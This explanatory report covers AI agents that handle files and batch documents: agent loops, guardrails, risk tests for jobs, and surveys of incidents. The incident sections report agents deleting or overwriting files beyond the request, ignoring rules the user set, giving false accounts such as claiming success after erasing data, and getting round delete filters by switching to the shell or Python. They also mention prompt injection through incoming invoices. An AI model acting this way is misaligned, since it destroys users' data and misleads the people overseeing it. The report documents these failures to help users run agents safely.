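# Using AI agents safely for file management and batch document processing: sandboxes, dry runs and approval steps

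## What does an AI agent do when it works on files?

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and seeing the results. An agent can rename the photographs in a folder, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. Programmers were the first to use such agents in large numbers, but program code is stored in ordinary files, and people now use the same software to sort downloads, rename scans and copy figures from invoices into spreadsheets. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex, the company's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users. About a fifth were knowledge workers, who mainly used it to make things like reports and spreadsheets. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI had said in May that most tasks people gave Codex were no longer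 coding tasks.

An agent that can move a file can usually overwrite or delete it too, and can do so hundreds of times in a few minutes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Makers and users of agents try to prevent such damage with guardrails: limits on what the agent can reach, trial runs, questions to the user, and ways to undo changes. Each guardrail acts at a particular point in the agent's work cycle, so this section describes that cycle first.

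### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text, and has no access to a disk. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont help page on one widely used coding agent, explains that the model never touches the machine directly but requests a tool, which carries out the action. The harness is the program between the model and the computer that executes the model's actions and applies the rules on what the model may do. One such action is a tool call, a short structured message with the name of a tool and its inputs, such as the file-reading tool and the path of the file to read.

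*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of the cycle in Codex. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, the current folder, and descriptions of the available tools and the permissions in force, then sends it to the model. The model produces either a closing message for the user or a tool call. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a closing message. In Bolin's example, the tool call is the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a text file, and the harness includes those contents in the next prompt.

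One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each one makes the prompt longer. A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so when the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version and continues from there. This will eventually happen on a job with many files.

The agent's main output is usually the changed files, as Bolin points out for code, but the cycle always ends with a message. The model generates a message such as "I have sorted your invoices" the same way it generates all its other text, and nothing in the loop itself checks that message against the state of the folder.

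### Built-in tools and shell commands

The harness gives the model two ways to access files. The first is a set of built-in tools for operations such as reading, writing, editing and searching. The harness carries out these operations itself, so it can check the exact path in each call and then allow the call, refuse it or prompt the user.

The second route is the shell. A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program, such as one that moves or deletes files. Agents need the shell because it can start any program on the computer, while their built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and listed no built-in tool dedicated to moving or renaming files. Even an ordinary job like sorting a folder therefore runs mostly through the shell.

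The harness has much less information when the agent runs a command, because it has only the command's text, which may not show which files the program will touch. For example, `mv a.pdf b.pdf` names both files, but `python sort_invoices.py` could move a thousand files without naming any of them. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, rules that forbid access to a path cover the built-in tools and the file commands that the harness recognises, such as `cat` and `sed`, but not a Python script that opens files itself.

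An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the account that started it, so an agent on someone's own computer can read, change and delete whatever that person can. That includes the tax records next to the invoices and any folder that syncs with a cloud drive. The operating system treats a delete command from the agent as the user's own.

### Four tool calls on a folder of invoices

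Suppose a small firm has a folder of 1,200 supplier invoices in PDF, with names like `scan_0417.pdf`. The owner asks an agent to rename each file by date, supplier and invoice number, sort the files into one folder per supplier, read the amounts into a spreadsheet and remove the duplicates. *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's guide to its agent for office work, suggests similar tasks, such as batch renaming, sorting hundreds of downloads and turning a folder of receipts into an expense report. With tools like those of Claude Code, the job might begin as follows.

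The first call lists the folder with `ls`. This changes nothing, and Claude Code runs it without asking anyone. A file list can still mislead the model if it is incomplete. According to Anthropic's tool reference, some versions of Claude Code search for files with a tool that returns at most 100 of them and flags when the list is cut short. If the model overlooked the flag, it would plan for 100 invoices and leave the other 1,100 where they were.

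The second call reads `scan_0417.pdf` with the built-in Read tool. Claude Code passes short PDFs to the model whole and longer ones in page ranges. Reading leaves the file on the disk unchanged but puts its contents in the prompt, which goes to the company that runs the model unless the model runs on the firm's own computer. The model finds the supplier's name (Hartmann), a date in March and the invoice number (2291).

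The third call moves the file: `mv scan_0417.pdf Hartmann/2026-03-14_Hartmann_2291.pdf`. The files have now changed, but the owner could easily undo the move. Suppose, though, that `scan_0893.pdf` is a corrected version of the same invoice, with the same date and number. The agent gives it the same new name, and on macOS and Linux `mv` by default replaces an existing file of that name without warning. The original invoice is then lost, although nobody asked for a deletion at this stage and the command doesn't mention one.

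The fourth call removes a supposed duplicate with `rm`, which deletes a file without putting it in the trash. The firm loses nothing if the two files are identical, but if the model matched them by supplier and amount, it may have deleted February's rent invoice because January's looked the same.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* separates read tools, which let the model see content, from write tools, which act on the user's environment and carry more risk. Deletion is the most obvious risk, but overwriting can also destroy data. Claude Code's Write tool creates a new file or completely replaces an existing one. Older Claude models had to read an existing file before overwriting it, but newer models can in many cases overwrite a file they have not read in that session. An agent saving a new `invoices.csv` could therefore erase last year's file of the same name without having read it.

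An agent would probably write a short script for all the moves and run it with one shell command, rather than repeat these calls 1,200 times. It may well need a script for the spreadsheet too, because the Read tool can't open Excel files and its error message can point the model to a script or a shell command instead. A single tool call may then carry out 1,200 file operations, and someone who looks only at that call sees little more than the script's name.

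The model also fills in whatever the request leaves open. In Anthropic's worked example *Organize files across your desktop*, the user asks the agent only to organise scattered files by their contents. The agent sorts more than 180 items into five folders, removes three empty files and four empty folders, and moves the backup folders into Documents. The user may have welcomed all of this, but the request did not mention deleting anything.

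### Current products and what they reach

Claude Cowork, now part of the Claude app, is Anthropic's agent for work other than programming. Since 6 October 2026, new tasks on the individual paid plans have run on Anthropic's servers. The agent reaches the user's computer through the desktop app and can read and write only in folders the user has connected. The code it writes runs elsewhere, in an isolated environment. But Anthropic notes that the agent can change or delete files outside the connected folders when it operates the screen directly, clicking and typing in the user's programs.

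Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, and its shell commands have the user's full access unless the user turns on a sandbox, which is off by default. OpenAI's Codex can also run locally. In the version that Zhong and colleagues examined, shell commands ran in a sandbox by default, and the built-in tools could change anything in the project folder but needed permission to read outside it and could not write there. The Codex desktop app is now called ChatGPT. Willison (2026) found in *Codex bundles LibreOffice* that it installs its own PDF tools and a complete office suite, which suggests that OpenAI expects people to use it for much more than code. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work, an AI tool capable of handling workloads* that the company added ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks on desktop, web and mobile, in July 2026.

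Microsoft has two equivalents. Copilot Cowork manages files in the user's OneDrive and, for work accounts, in SharePoint. Microsoft offers it in full to organisations and as a preview to private users. Copilot Actions works on local Windows files. Microsoft announced it for Windows Insiders, its volunteer testers, in November 2025 in *Copilot on Windows* (2025). Its access rights are unusual because the agent runs under its own account. That account can request access to six common folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop, according to spatwei's post on the technology site Slashdot, *New Agent Workspace feature comes with security warning from Microsoft*.

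Gemini CLI is a coding agent from Google. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, its built-in tools required approval before writing in the project folder and could not work outside it, but its sandbox for shell commands was optional.

### Where the guardrails act

The owner of the invoices might simply add "do not delete anything" to the request. That sentence becomes part of the prompt and influences what the model tries to do. It does not change what the harness will execute: as Anthropic puts it for Claude Code, the harness enforces the permission rules, and the model does not. The guardrails proper sit outside the model. In the order in which they come into play, they are:

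- A dry run reports what would change without changing it. For the invoices it would produce a list of 1,200 old names and 1,200 new ones, before the first move.
- A test copy is a separate copy of the files on which the user tries the job first.
- Permissions are rules on which tools and which paths the agent may use. The harness checks them as it takes up each call, and the outcome can be to run the call, refuse it or ask the user.
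- An approval prompt is that question from the harness, just before an action, asking the user to allow or refuse it. In Claude Code it shows the command with a short description. In place of the user, an automated reviewer, which is a second model, can allow or block the action; terminal sessions of Claude Code now start in this mode. In bypass mode the harness skips the approval prompts, with a few exceptions: Claude Code still asks where a permission rule expressly requires a question.
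- A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, on which files and network addresses a program can reach. It holds for as long as the command runs, so it also constrains a script whose text gives nothing away.
- Staging holds all changes apart from the real files until the user accepts or discards them.
- Undo returns the files to an earlier state after the action, for instance from a snapshot, which is a saved state of the files.

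These safeguards can't replace one another, as the overwritten Hartmann invoice shows. Permissions and a sandbox would both have allowed the move, since the old and new paths were inside the agent's assigned folder. An approval prompt would have displayed a harmless-looking `mv` command, with no sign that a file with that name already existed. A dry run would have listed the same new name twice, but a person or a simple program would still have had to find the duplicate among 1,200 lines. A snapshot taken before the job would have let the owner restore the invoice, but only if they found out it was missing.

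## What makes a file or document task low-risk?

Some file jobs need few guardrails because mistakes are easy to notice and fix. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Those terms are broad, and someone about to give an agent a folder needs questions they can answer in a few minutes. Five questions cover most file jobs.

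### Five tests

1. Can every step be reversed? A move is reversible if someone has recorded the old and new paths. A deletion or an overwrite is reversible only if another copy exists, and nobody can call back an email. The means of reversal has to exist before the job starts, because the agent may be no help afterwards. One reader of the blog post *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files in my Downloads* commented that the model could not put their folders back when asked.

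2. Is the set of files fixed, and small enough to list? "The 1,200 PDFs in this folder" is a fixed set, provided nobody adds scans while the agent works. "My old documents" is not, because the agent decides what counts as old. With a list, the owner can count: 1,199 files after the job would have exposed the overwritten Hartmann invoice. In Anthropic's desktop example, the agent reports "180+" items before the job and 189 in the new folders, which is too vague to show whether anything went missing.

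3. Can a rule check the result cheaply? A simple program can confirm that sorting left every file intact by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. It can also confirm that net amount plus tax equals the total. It can't tell whether a summary is fair, and often it can only check the form: `2026-03-14_Hartmann_2291.pdf` fits the naming pattern even if 14 March is the due date and not the invoice date.

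4. Does the job avoid combining documents from strangers with a way to send data out? A document can contain a prompt injection, which is text that the agent mistakes for instructions from its user. Anyone can email a firm an invoice. If the agent that reads it can also send email or open web pages, a hidden instruction could make it pass the firm's files to an attacker. Cutting off the network is enough to pass this test, although the agent could still damage the files within its reach.

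5. What does one silent error cost? A silent error is a wrong change or value that raises no warning and looks plausible. A holiday photo in the wrong folder costs a minute of searching. A spreadsheet that lists €7,100 for an invoice of €1,100 may lead the firm to overpay by €6,000.

The owner can weigh that cost against the time saved. Suppose, for illustration, that reading an invoice by hand costs €1 in wages and the agent gets one invoice in a hundred wrong. Leaving its work unchecked then saves money only if the average error costs less than €100, because 1% of €100 is the €1 saved. In general, it saves money only if *p* × *c* < *s*, where *p* is the share of documents with an error, *c* the average cost of an error and *s* the saving per document. The average can be low even if a rare error would be disastrous, so a job in which one error could ruin the firm is not low-risk, whatever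 the average.

Changing the setup is often enough to make a task pass a test. Keeping a complete copy makes a job reversible, and a written list fixes the set of files. The harm an error does is harder to change, since it depends on what people later do with the documents. When errors do little harm, as with photo tags, it hardly matters that no rule can check them. But a person has to check every result if errors could do serious harm and no rule can catch them, and the agent then saves much less time than it seems to.

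### Eight common jobs

The ratings below assume that the agent works in one connected folder.

| Job | Reversible? | Fixed list? | Can a rule check it? | Safe with network access? | Cost of one silent error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting copies | Yes, the originals stay | Yes | Yes, by count and checksum | Yes, if it sorts by name or type | A minute of searching | Low risk |
| Renaming | Yes, with a list of old and new names | Yes | Pattern and clashes only | Not if it reads outside documents | A file that is hard to find | Low risk with the list |
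| Format conversion | Yes, if the originals stay | Yes | Partly: page counts, but not lost comments | Yes, if an ordinary converter does the work | Small while the originals exist | Low risk |
| Tagging | Yes | Often not, as new files arrive | No | Not if it reads outside documents | Small, unless a tag decides what to delete | Low risk for search |
| Removing duplicates | Only if it sets files aside | Not if it searches the whole disk | Yes for identical files, no for similar ones | Yes, if it compares checksums | Loss of the only copy | Low risk for identical files set aside, otherwise high |
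| Extracting fields | Yes, it only reads the originals | Yes | Partly: totals, but not due dates | Not with outside documents | A wrong payment or tax figure | Medium to high |
| Redacting before publication | Not after publication | Yes | Only for known names and numbers | Not with outside documents | Exposure of a person or a secret | High: a person reads every page |
| Editing contracts in bulk | Until someone sends or signs them | Not until someone has found every affected contract | It can show each change but not judge its meaning | Not with outside drafts | A changed obligation | High: a person reviews every change |

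### The four steps of the invoice job

Sorting is the safest step. Once each file has the right supplier in its name, a short program can put it in the right folder, and you can count the files to confirm that all 1,200 arrived.

Renaming is nearly as safe if the owner keeps the list of old and new names and a program rejects duplicate names. The duplicate check alone would have stopped the corrected Hartmann invoice from replacing the original. A wrong date in a file name is harder to catch, but it does little harm as long as people open the invoice before acting on it.

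Filling in the spreadsheet doesn't change the invoices, but an error at this step can cost more money than an error at any other. Checking that the net amount and tax add up to the total catches many misread totals, but no similar calculation can check due dates. A few wrong rows are acceptable in a rough overview of the year's spending but not in a payment run.

Removing duplicates is the riskiest step as the owner worded it, because it deletes files. A program can find identical files by checksum and move the spare copies to a separate folder. But two scans of the same paper invoice have different checksums, and so do an invoice and its corrected version, so a person has to look at those pairs.

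The steps also share a weakness because they all rely on the same reading of each invoice. If the model mistakes the due date for the invoice date, the wrong date ends up in the file name, the spreadsheet and the search for duplicates. Comparing the file names with the spreadsheet wouldn't catch the error, because the dates would match.

The invoices come from outside the firm, so the job as a whole passes the fourth test only if the agent can't send data out. Anthropic also advises Cowork users to avoid giving access to sensitive files such as financial documents, which this folder contains. At the least, the owner should connect a copy of the folder that holds only the invoices.

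### A written program or the model's judgement?

An agent can write a short program that applies one rule to every file, or it can read each document and decide case by case. The program is the better choice if the user can state the rule so completely in advance that two people applying it by hand would get the same result. Sorting files into folders by type meets this test, but putting each file where the user would look for it does not.

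A person can read a thirty-line program, try it on a copy and then run it themselves. The program gives the same result each time for the same files, whereas the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may act differently even when the prompts look identical. A simple renaming program also handles the text of an invoice as data, so an instruction hidden there has no effect. But if the program's rule is wrong, it repeats the mistake 1,200 times. An owner who can't read code also gains less from this approach, and should have the program print its planned changes so they can read them before it makes any.

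OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) describes how Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor, uses Codex to write scripts that update assignments and calendars in his university's course system. Inoue estimates that this saves four to five hours a week.

The model's judgement is needed when the documents vary more than a rule can cover. If all 1,200 invoices came from one supplier, they would probably share a layout, and a program could take the invoice number from the same spot on each page, which it could not do with invoices from two hundred suppliers. The Downloads folder clean-up involved both kinds of work. Cowork first sorted the files by type within minutes, then opened the vaguely named ones to suggest better names, and the blogger judged those suggestions about 70% accurate.

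Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much users leave for the model to decide. Calculations and translations score lowest, while apps, games and presentations score near the top. In low-scoring tasks, the source largely determines the right answer, so a reviewer can check the result against it. These tasks can still be too complex for a short program, as translating a contract is.

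For the invoices, it works best to combine the model with a simple program. The model reads each PDF and writes the date, supplier and number into a manifest, a list of every planned file operation. The program then checks the manifest for clashing names and moves the files. This still relies on 1,200 judgements by the model, but the model never moves a file itself.

### Does a harmless request limit the harm?

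The tests so far judge a job by its description, but descriptions have been poor predictors of the damage an agent does. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, one user asked an agent to reorganise a folder and lost years of teaching materials. Another asked an agent to rename a directory, and the agent deleted it. A third wanted one file moved and lost a whole project. In 50 of the 290 reports, the model interpreted the task correctly but went beyond its scope. Among cases where the extent of the harm was known, 42% involved damage outside the project folder.

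The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often a renaming job goes wrong. But it is enough to show that the tests are inadequate in their simple form. The request to rename a directory would have passed the first test because renaming is reversible, but the agent then did something else.

The tests can still be used despite this objection, but only if three of them apply to everything the agent can reach: whether the owner could restore every file, whether they could list the files, and whether the agent could send any of them out. Renaming files would then pass in an isolated copy but fail on a whole disk without a backup. The copy must also contain the files' actual contents. In one of the reports, Cowork copied 110 legal documents as empty placeholders, because the contents were still in iCloud, and then deleted the originals.

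Limiting an agent's access doesn't prevent errors in its results. An agent confined to a copy of the invoices can still enter €7,100 instead of €1,100, and the harm comes when somebody pays the bill. The kind of task therefore still matters, and the earlier tests on rule checks and the consequences of an error still apply.

### What people delegate

Most of the available figures come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from May 2026, classified by an automated system. Business processes and operations, which include reconciling spreadsheets and merging scattered updates into a report, made up 33.4% of sessions. Writing and other content creation made up 16.4%, and document processing and extraction 4.1%. Anthropic gave no separate figure for tidying files, and the sample covered only organisations, so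 it reveals little about people who sort their own downloads.

According to OpenAI, 72% of knowledge workers who use Codex produce documents, spreadsheets or similar output in a given week, and 46% have it write code. Many people outside software jobs could therefore already choose a written program over case-by-case judgement. Use is still uneven. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 17.3% of OpenAI's active users on organisational accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% on personal accounts.

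People are also delegating longer jobs to agents. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Some of the fastest growth is in legal work, where an unnoticed error can be expensive. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the number of weekly enterprise Codex users has grown 108-fold in legal work since February, compared with 5-fold in engineering, though legal work presumably started from a much smaller base.

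Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to measuring risk. Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. These figures are less reassuring for file work because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and because Claude rated each call in isolation, so it could easily have rated a move that overwrites another file as reversible. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a batch job of 1,200 calls would include about ten irreversible ones.

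Anthropic also found that new Claude Code users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right for programming, but monitoring would not help much with a script that moves 1,200 invoices in a few seconds, because the job would be over before anyone could interrupt it.

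### Official advice on choosing tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should extend an agent's autonomy in stages, as they learn its limits. A person should approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are. The agencies also want safeguards to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself, as happened in several of the reported losses.

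For repetitive tasks, the agencies suggest considering simpler solutions first, including dropping the task. The invoice owner could ask the largest suppliers for electronic invoices with machine-readable fields, which would leave far fewer PDFs for the model to process. The agencies point to frameworks from the standards bodies NIST in the United States and ETSI in Europe, but they consider the standards relevant to agents immature. Until those standards improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

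Anthropic's safety advice is more permissive. It allows sensitive work but recommends manual approval for that work and for anything that would be hard to undo. It also recommends a dedicated working folder and backups. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, a university help page, gives similar advice and recommends consulting the data's owner where appropriate. Anthropic's own desktop example, which invites users to grant access to a cluttered desktop "and walk away", doesn't fit well with this advice.

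Taken literally, the agencies' rule would exclude the invoices, which contain prices and bank details. But the agencies wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. A small firm could reasonably accept more risk, as long as the agent works on a copy and cannot send data out, and a person checks the amounts before anyone pays.

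## How do agents damage files?

The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected are the most detailed record so far of how agents damage files. They include the lost teaching materials and the deleted directory from the last section. The agents in these reports overwrote files slightly more often than they deleted them, though deletions attract the most attention. After doing the damage, most agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

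### Where the reports come from

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of them (205) are issues filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). They cover 13 harnesses. Claude Code had the most reports (97), followed by Codex (61) and Cursor (37), another coding agent. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and any case where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

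The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, in which an agent caused confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent. The other 83 describe weaknesses, flaws with no demonstrated harm. To label the causes and effects, the researchers analysed 100 reports themselves, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels by hand.

### What happened to the files

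The figures below cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out the cases where the report didn't contain the answer.

| | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote or corrupted files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Harm outside the project folder | 42% (system files 15%, the user's own files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How the agent reacted | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
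| When the user noticed | At once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with much effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

Overwriting is common because an agent can change a file either by editing the relevant passage or by writing out the whole file again from the text in its prompt. If the prompt holds only part of the file, the second method destroys the rest. In one report, Gemini CLI read only fragments of some large files and saved each fragment over the whole file. In another, Claude Code replaced a document instead of editing it, and the table of contents disappeared. An agent adding new invoices to a long spreadsheet could lose last year's rows the same way.

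An agent can also damage a file while making the change the user wanted. Codex on Windows sometimes saved text in the wrong character encoding, which garbles every letter outside the English alphabet. In the invoice spreadsheet, a supplier called Müller would become MÃ¼ller, and a later search for "Müller" would find nothing.

Many agents may have carried on because `rm` and `mv` normally print nothing when they succeed, so the next prompt contains no sign of the damage. False reports are worse, because they can stop the user from looking for damage. One agent erased a file's contents and then reported "No problems occurred". In another case, Claude reported that it had fixed 15 of 15 errors in a document, but it had invented data and left the document worse than before.

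Four in ten losses were at least partly permanent. Programmers probably recover more of their files than most people do, since they usually keep their code in git, a program that stores earlier versions. Many of the easy recoveries took a single git command. A folder of scanned invoices rarely has a similar version history.

### Mistakes by the model

Many of the losses have more than one cause. Zhong and colleagues found the harness at fault in 218 of the 290 reports, the model in 168 and the user in 105. The harness count is highest partly because many of the reports describe bugs in permission settings and sandboxes that damaged no files.

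In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal. Claude Code did this with the teaching materials when it deleted the files it could not categorise instead of archiving them. Deleting them was a plausible way to tidy the folder, but it wasn't what the user meant by tidy.

The model can also understand the task but apply it to too many files. One user asked Copilot to delete the files it had created, and Copilot deleted all the project's code. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder. Codex deleted about 700 GB of files across the C: drive. The student noticed only when error messages appeared about files the agent had no permission to delete.

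Agents can also fail to follow a condition in a request. Another user told Claude Code to remove a folder only if it was empty, but the agent removed it with files inside that were not duplicates. In the invoice job, the agent should similarly delete a file only if an identical one exists.

In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction that was still in its prompt. One user's rules file allowed Codex to delete only inside the project folder, but over two days it deleted personal photos from a folder on another drive. In 28 reports, the instruction was no longer in the prompt. Harnesses shorten the conversation when it gets too long, and a rule from the beginning can drop out. In the invoice job, "Do not delete anything" may be gone by the nine-hundredth invoice. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, OpenClaw, whose user had told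 it only to suggest which emails to delete. After the harness shortened the conversation, that instruction was gone and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model would not solve this problem, since no model can follow an instruction it no longer has.

Another 21 reports involve prompt injection. In the remaining 27 cases of model error, the model understood the task but misused a command. These mistakes caused some of the largest losses, often through a single wrong character.

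### How one character widens a deletion

Before a program runs, the shell splits the command into pieces at the spaces and replaces certain characters. A tilde (`~`) at the start of a piece becomes the path of the user's home folder, which holds their documents, pictures and desktop. An asterisk (`*`) becomes a list of the files in the current folder. The program receives only the resulting pieces, so it can't check them against what the command's author intended.

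In December 2025, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old code repository. Willison (2025) quotes the command that it ran:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

For a user called anna on a Mac, this is what happens:

1. The shell splits the line into the program `rm`, the options `-rf` and four paths.
2. It replaces `~/` with `/Users/anna/`.
3. `rm` deletes the folders `tests`, `patches` and `plan`, which are plausible targets for a clean-up.
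4. `rm` moves on to `/Users/anna/`. The `r` option includes every folder inside it, and the `f` option suppresses any questions. Nothing goes to the trash.

An earlier mistake can also lead an agent to put a tilde in a delete command. The shell replaces the tilde automatically, but most other programs treat it as an ordinary character. Suppose the agent writes a Python script that saves the sorted invoices to `~/Invoices/sorted`. Unless the script converts the path, Python creates a folder named `~` inside the current folder. If the agent later tries to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell turns the tilde into `/Users/anna`, and the command deletes the home folder. Quotation marks (`rm -rf '~'`) or a leading `./` (`rm -rf ./~`) would have limited the deletion to the folder named `~`. One of the reports describes this kind of mistake by an agent that tried to delete a file named `~`.

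Spaces cause similar trouble. Say the firm keeps older scans in a folder called `Invoices old`, next to the current `Invoices`. The command `rm -rf "Invoices old"` deletes the old scans. Without the quotation marks, the shell treats the folder name as two names. `rm` then deletes `Invoices` with its 1,200 files and leaves the old scans in place. It also looks for a folder called `old`, which doesn't exist, but the `f` option suppresses the error message. A misplaced space after a tilde and slash, as in `rm -rf ~/ scans`, makes `rm` delete the home folder instead.

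On Windows, the same kind of error can wipe a whole drive, because a path cut short may leave only `D:\`. In one of the reports, faulty quotation marks led Cursor to delete more than 350 GB from a D: drive, even though the user had turned on protection against deletions and for files outside the project. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a script meant to clear temporary Python folders that instead erased the drive because of one misplaced backslash.

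A job can run well for months before an agent damages files. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the Antigravity agent describes scripts that had downloaded and indexed issues of digital journals for months. After a minor download error, the user told the agent to delete that session's working folders and start again. By the user's account, the agent misread the path and wiped the C: drive. The request was routine, and the task was much closer to batch document work than to programming.

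An agent can delete the wrong folder even when the path looks right. Many programs find the home folder through a variable called `$HOME`. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on several cases in which GPT-5.6 had set this variable to a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This could happen, for example, if the change applied to only one command and a later command deleted `$HOME` when the variable was back to its usual value. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the tech investor Matt Shumer lost nearly all the files on a Mac that month. Shumer's agent was running in full-access mode, and Sottiaux said most of the cases occurred in that mode without a sandbox or automated reviewer. OpenAI has since changed Codex to check the target of a deletion command before running it, according to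 Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*.

Agents can also delete files outside the intended folder by following links. A link is a file system entry that points to a file or folder stored elsewhere, and a program that deletes a folder may follow the links inside it and delete what they point to. When Claude Code removed spare working copies of a project on Windows, the deletion followed links in those copies into the user's personal folders.

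### Where the harness fell short

Harnesses have rules to stop such commands, but Zhong and colleagues found that guardrails had failed in 147 reports. In 77 of these, the agent used the shell to do something that the rules for the built-in tools would have prevented. One Cursor user had turned on a setting that protects files from deletion. The setting covered Cursor's own delete tool, but the agent deleted files with a PowerShell command instead.

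Many harnesses therefore also filter shell commands, but a filter checks only the command's text. This limitation contributed to 52 reports. Codex, for instance, blocked `rm` even in full-access mode, but the agent deleted the files through Python. A command that looks safe can also do harm. `find` normally searches for files, so a user might well allow it permanently, but `find -delete` deletes whatever it finds.

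A sandbox works however a command is worded, but it can block legitimate work while leaving valuable files exposed. Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports of this problem. People then tend to switch the sandbox off. One user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had turned on full access because Codex could create files in the sandbox only by running Python scripts, and about 240 GB disappeared from the user's D: drive.

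The researchers see a more general problem in 130 reports. Users or developers have to set the agent's rules before anyone knows what the job will need. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The owner of the invoices could easily turn off delete protection too, since a strict ban on deletion would block the last step of the job. Moving duplicates to a separate folder avoids this conflict because the agent never needs permission to delete.

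### What users approved

In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often after growing tired of approval prompts. One user clicked "allow always" while Gemini CLI was installing software, and the agent then deleted the contents of the home folder, including Documents and Downloads. Another user approved a series of `rm -rf` commands without reading them.

In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Codex at one point displayed only the first of several chained commands, so the user could approve a harmless command and unknowingly run the others. An action is just as hard to judge when the prompt shows only a script's name.

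At least one approval prompt in the collection worked. A user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the user could refuse. There were probably many more such cases, but people seldom publicly report a loss that didn't happen, so the collection can't show how often approval prompts work.

### Later counts

Two more collections have appeared since. Wang and colleagues gathered reports and checked them against the most detailed source they could find. They counted 199 incidents that met their criteria, 63 from all of 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Many of these are demonstrations by security researchers, but 72 caused actual harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm (32 of 72). The most common cause was an action on the wrong target, such as the wrong path or recipient (23).

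*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. In 92 of them, a system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. Both collections cover much more than files, including payments and customer service, so their totals are not directly comparable with those of Zhong and colleagues. In both, however, ordinary mistakes do much of the harm, and they may be a more likely problem than hackers.

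### Why these counts give no rate

The invoice owner can't tell from any of these collections how likely a loss is. The number of known incidents is the number of sessions people run with agents, times the share in which an agent damages files, times the share of those losses that someone makes public and researchers then find. Zhong and colleagues found 158 incidents. If there were a billion sessions in the period, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and researchers found one loss in a hundred, agents damaged files in about one session in 63,000. If researchers found only one loss in ten thousand, the rate was about one session in 630. The AI companies know roughly how many sessions there are, but everyone has to guess what share of losses researchers find.

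The rise from 63 incidents to 136 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Agents may have become more likely to cause damage, but far more people were also using them, and journalists had started to take an interest. Comparisons between products have the same problem. Claude Code accounts for a third of the 290 reports, but that could reflect its large user base and busy public page for complaints.

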